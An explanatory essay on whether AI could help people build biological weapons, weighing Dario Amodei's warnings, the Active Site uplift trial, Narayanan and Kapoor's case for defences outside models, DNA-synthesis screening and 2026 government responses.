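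Checking whether a design works is far harder in biology. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes how Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. AI can therefore invent in biology too, but these researchers could test their designs on bacteria, which grow overnight and cost almost nothing. Someone designing a virus to spread among people could not test it without releasing it. The chemists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because they had no safe way to learn which of their 40,000 predictions were true.

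The defence was also unusually easy, because HAWK's designers only had to withdraw a proposal, whereas nobody can replace the human immune system if it proves vulnerable.

### Amodei's use of Joy

Dario Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026, about three weeks before the results of the Active Site trial. He took the title of one section, "A surprising and terrible empowerment", from Bill Joy, who had argued that new weapons would need knowledge but no rare materials, and had said little about skill. Amodei accepts that a biological weapon still takes enormous expertise, but fears that AI will supply it by guiding an ordinary person through the work over weeks or months, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

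Amodei's central claim is that powerful AI would break the link between ability and restraint. It would give "the disturbed loner who wants to kill people" a virologist's ability without a virologist's reasons for restraint, so both N and p in the formula for yearly risk would rise.

The evidence for the link is fairly good. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. The evidence that AI is breaking the link is weaker. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 LLMs might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Active Site tested models from that period, and its results are compatible with a doubling on a typical laboratory task but make a tripling unlikely. Models have improved since then,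 which supports his forecast more than his estimate for mid-2025.

Amodei thinks the best objection, which he has rarely seen anyone make, is that many violent people are impulsive, and months of careful laboratory work may not appeal to them, with or without help. The Active Site trial gives this some support. Its participants were paid by the hour, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions, and nearly all of those who stayed failed to finish the core tasks. Amodei replies that ideologically motivated terrorists can be very patient, as the September 11 hijackers were, and that motive and ability have to coincide only once. He doesn't expect an attack as soon as one becomes possible, but he sees a serious risk over several years and millions of people.

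Most of his biological warning is about a catastrophe with perhaps millions of deaths, not the end of civilization. The exception is mirror life, which he thinks could in the worst case destroy all life on Earth. He adds that only an AI far more capable than any at the time could speed up its creation. His warning is therefore about recipes for ruin only if AI gets much better at discovery.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought Amodei's essay more valuable for its remedies than for its warnings. The remedies start with the AI companies. Amodei describes Anthropic's classifiers as robust, but they make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some of its models, and he fears that competitors will leave them out to save money. Nielsen identified the same problem with safety that depends on the market.

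### Defences outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put the main defences outside the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it without extraordinary measures. They think trying to build a model that nobody can misuse is like trying to build a computer that nobody can use for harm. A request for a persuasive e-mail usually looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. The e-mail service is better placed to stop a fraudulent message because it can see who else received it and what it links to.

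They therefore favour resilience, meaning stronger versions of society's existing defences, over keeping powerful models in a few hands. They expect restrictions on models to become harder to enforce as the cost of building them falls, and worry that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. They point out that in computer security, tools that find flaws automatically have helped defenders as well as attackers, because defenders can use them first. The HAWK attack fits this pattern, since it came to light before anyone relied on the scheme.

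The biological equivalent of the e-mail service is a company that makes DNA to order. It can check a customer's identity and order no matter whether the plan came from Claude, a downloaded model without safeguards or a library. David Manheim, who founded a research organisation on long-term risks, told Transformer that most of the measures needed against biological risks do not involve AI. A vaccine factory or a better system for detecting outbreaks would also help against natural diseases and laboratory accidents.

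This is the more dependable approach where such defences exist, but in biology many of them are still weak. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu, and when he wrote, no federal law required American suppliers to screen their orders. He supports making screening compulsory, alongside safeguards on models. He also doubts defences that start after an attack, because a disease spreads by itself while people have to organise testing and vaccination. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on society having time to adapt, and a contagious disease could do much of its damage first.

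Governments began to act on both kinds of defence later in 2026. The United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. The lab's work includes speeding up vaccine research and making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon.
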